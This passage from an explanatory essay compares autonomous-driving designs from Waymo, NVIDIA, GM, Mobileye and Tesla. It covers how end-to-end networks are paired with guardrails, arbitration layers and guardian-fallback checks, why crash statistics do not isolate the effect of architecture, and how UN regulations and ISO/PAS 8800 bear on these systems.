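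A decoder uses both routes to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory. Training can use errors in the trajectory to adjust the whole model, as in UniAD. The validation layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so its model provides only hints. Mobileye plans a similar split. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a layer for slower reasoning about context, which Mobileye keeps separate from fast, safety-critical decisions. In both designs, a very large network has a fairly small role in control.

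**NVIDIA** gives its reasoning model, Alpamayo, more authority. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry event in Japan, summarises a talk by NVIDIA's Matt Cragun. Alpamayo and a conventional stack each produce a trajectory, and the arbitration layer evaluates both and chooses one.

The version NVIDIA announced in August 2026 has 34 billion weights. NVIDIA shrinks it to about 2 billion for use in a car, partly by training a small model to imitate the large one. Waymo also trains small models this way. Engineers have to test the small model itself, because it may not have learned the large one's behaviour in rare situations.

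Alpamayo can also output reasons for its decisions, which NVIDIA says makes its driving explainable and auditable. But these reasons are also outputs of the network, and might not be what determined the trajectory. Engineers could test the connection by changing the reason inside the model, for instance from "the van is stopped" to "the van is leaving", and checking whether the trajectory changes to match.

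*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes GM's design, in which shared networks process the sensor data and further networks turn the result into readable tracks and maps. The planner receives these along with the embeddings. Agarwal, who directs the development of GM's onboard software, argues that adding limits to an end-to-end network makes it safer but leaves it hard to inspect and validate. He claims that GM's design solves this problem and learns from less data, but he gives no measurements.

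**Mobileye**, the company behind the 2016 proof about learning in parts, now also uses end-to-end learning. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes combining this with dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting. Company slides also list analytic calculations such as time to contact and RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), a set of formulas for safe distances. Mobileye says RSS separates correct driving decisions from incorrect ones, but it can do this only if the measured distances are right.

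Nikkei Business also quotes a PwC consultant as saying that hybrids of rules and end-to-end networks have become mainstream. Some companies still prefer a single network. At the same event, the Japanese company Turing described one model that drives a minivan from camera images, though its chief technology officer wanted to use language as an intermediate step so people could understand the model's decisions.

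### A check with the same blind spot

Suppose a van blocks the lane 40 metres ahead, but perception puts it at 45 metres. The network plans to stop after 40 metres, and a guardrail checks that the plan leaves a gap of at least 3 metres. If the guardrail uses the same measurement as the network, it calculates a gap of 5 metres and approves a trajectory that ends at the van's bumper. With its own radar reading of 40 metres, it would calculate a gap of zero and reject the plan.

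If perception misses the van completely, a guardrail that relies on the same perception would approve driving straight on. More elaborate rules wouldn't help, because the van would be missing from their input too.

Some checks need much less information about the surroundings. Code needs only the trajectory and the car's speed to reject a turn that is too sharp for that speed. It can use a stored map to detect a path that leaves the road. These checks catch absurd outputs, and on a narrow taxiway or an empty motorway they might catch most dangerous ones. On a city street, however, the worst trajectories are often physically ordinary but would hit a person or a vehicle.

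Waymo calls its validation layer independent and separate, but the layer is itself AI-based. According to the company's 2025 description, the decoder that generates the trajectory also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies heavily on these signals, one mistake could affect both the trajectory and the check. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes, how often it does so needlessly, or how many bad trajectories it misses.

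Agarwal says that GM's guardrails can use the same perception outputs as the planner. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing as well as in planning and execution. This would be an advantage if the conventional stack interprets the sensor data separately, although two separate programs can still fail together when low sun blinds their cameras.

Another weakness of readable outputs in these designs is that they show only part of what the planner receives. In a traditional modular stack, the planner gets information about the van only from the object list, so an engineer who reads the list can see everything the planner received about it. In Waymo's and GM's systems, the planner also receives embeddings, so the list could correctly show a van at 40 metres while something in the embeddings causes the planner to ignore it.

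Hu and colleagues found a harmless version of this in UniAD, which sometimes planned a sensible path around an object that its tracker had missed. The extra route from the cameras to the planner made the car safer in those cases, but it also means that the object list no longer records all the evidence behind a decision. Crash investigators would therefore learn less from the list than they learned from the logs in Tempe.

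### Choosing between two trajectories

An arbitration layer has a harder task than a guardrail, because rejecting one trajectory means accepting another. Suppose the reasoning model identifies an object in the lane as an empty bag and plans to drive on, while the conventional stack treats it as an unknown obstacle and plans to brake hard. To choose correctly, the arbiter must determine whether the object is a bag, which is the problem the two stacks were supposed to solve.

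If the conventional stack brakes needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres and the reasoning model once every 10,000, an arbiter that always chose the slower trajectory would make the car brake needlessly at least once every 1,000 kilometres. The car would lose the main benefit of the better model. It also isn't always obvious which trajectory is more cautious. If one passes a stopped van on the left and the other on the right, the arbiter can't average the two, because a path halfway between them leads into the van.

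According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and the conventional stack adds redundancy and guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the system. Neither description explains how the evaluator decides. The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture and, like it, depends on a switch that detects danger in time.

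Mobileye has published a more definite rule. A primary system predicts, for example, where the lane is. A guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and a fallback makes its own prediction. The car uses the primary system's prediction if it passes the check, and the fallback's otherwise.

The rule avoids a common problem with redundant sensors. If any one of three sensors can make the car brake, needless braking roughly triples, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. A majority vote would help with a yes-or-no decision, but three predictions of a lane's position may all differ slightly, leaving no majority.

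If each of the three systems fails with probability ε, and the failures are independent, the result is wrong in these cases:

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε²;
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε);
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

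The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three systems. If each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million.

Mobileye states the independence condition in its theorem, and the result depends almost entirely on it, as in the 2016 proof. Suppose the guardian wrongly accepts 10% of the primary's mistakes, perhaps because both use the same cameras. The combination then fails about once in 10,000 decisions, which is 34 times as often as with independent errors but still a tenth as often as the primary alone. A developer could estimate this rate by collecting the primary's mistakes and counting how many the guardian accepted.

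### Why crash rates don't settle it

Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, based on well over 100 million miles without a driver. This is strong evidence that a system with large networks and a separate check can drive well within Waymo's service areas. It doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the check, because Waymo's cars also have LiDAR, radar and detailed maps, and the company chooses where they operate.

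Tesla's figures are for a human and a network together. Tesla compares the supervised system with Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The supervised system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road. Tesla considers this the most direct comparison because the cars come from one fleet and record data in the same way.

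But drivers choose when to turn the system on, and the comparison doesn't control for weather, darkness, traffic density or difficult situations such as construction zones. For example, suppose people crash once per million miles in easy conditions and four times per million in difficult ones, and the system is exactly as safe as they are. If 90% of the system's miles are easy, it averages 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only half of the manual miles are easy, the manual average is 2.5. The system would appear 48% safer only because more of its miles were easy.

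These numbers are invented, and the real bias may be much smaller. Tesla separates its results by type of road, which removes some of the difference. But Tesla describes the results as observational associations, not as estimates of cause and effect.

Tesla's European tests covered 793,000 miles in eight countries, with professional test drivers and no collisions attributed to the system's performance. The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as one per 265,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of particular situations on fixed routes in six cities, without a safety-critical event. The fixed routes partly control for weather and time of day, but these tests don't compare one architecture with another.

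Comparing Tesla's rate with Waymo's wouldn't isolate the effect of the architecture either, because the two companies differ in sensors, maps, roads and human supervision. A useful experiment would put two programs in the same cars, with the same sensors, and assign them to trips at random. Waymo may have come closest to this. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that the company had found that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

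Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) gives no figures from those tests, and notes that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its lead over newer rivals. Thirumalai's statement deserves some weight because few companies have as much experience with driverless cars as Waymo. But without the results, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the end-to-end systems failed because of their architecture or because they needed more training.

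### What the rules ask for

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Tesla calls its network's way of choosing a trajectory "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations", and asks for five exemptions. It wants the car to be able to:

- start manoeuvres on motorways without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver;
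- do the same on other roads;
- start manoeuvres even if the driver has just received a warning about inattention;
- exceed the limit on sideways acceleration;
- exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic.

All five concern what the car does, regardless of whether a network or a hand-written rule made the decision. A modular stack that changed lanes by itself in the same way would need the same exemptions. A single network could also meet the acceleration limit if conventional code capped its output. Tesla objects that such restrictions can prevent safe and intuitive actions, and a cap could block an emergency swerve. But by Tesla's own figures, its supervised system reaches 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration 55% to 75% less often than people driving Teslas, so the cap would rarely matter in ordinary driving.

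Cars without a supervising driver need different evidence of safety. UN rules for automated driving increasingly rely on a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough, supported by tests, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in service. The PwC consultant at the Japanese event expected one new regulation, R185, to take effect in 2027 and suggested that Japan use it to assess driverless services. A safety case can cover either architecture, but the manufacturer of a single network has fewer intermediate results to include.

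ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, also leaves the choice of architecture open. The AI system can be a pedestrian detector or a network that drives the car. Developers who follow the specification set safety requirements for the system, show that their data suit those requirements, analyse possible errors and keep monitoring the system in use. This is easier to document for a narrow part. For a pedestrian detector, a developer can require a maximum rate of missed pedestrians at each distance. For a network that drives the car, the equivalent requirement is something like "drives safely", which the developer has to break down into many situations before anyone can test it.

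Companies also cite certificates. Mobileye says that in May 2026 the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its safety approach for driverless operation, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes development processes certified by TÜV SÜD. Such certificates are evidence that an outside body has examined how a company works, but they don't measure how often the arbiter picks the wrong trajectory.
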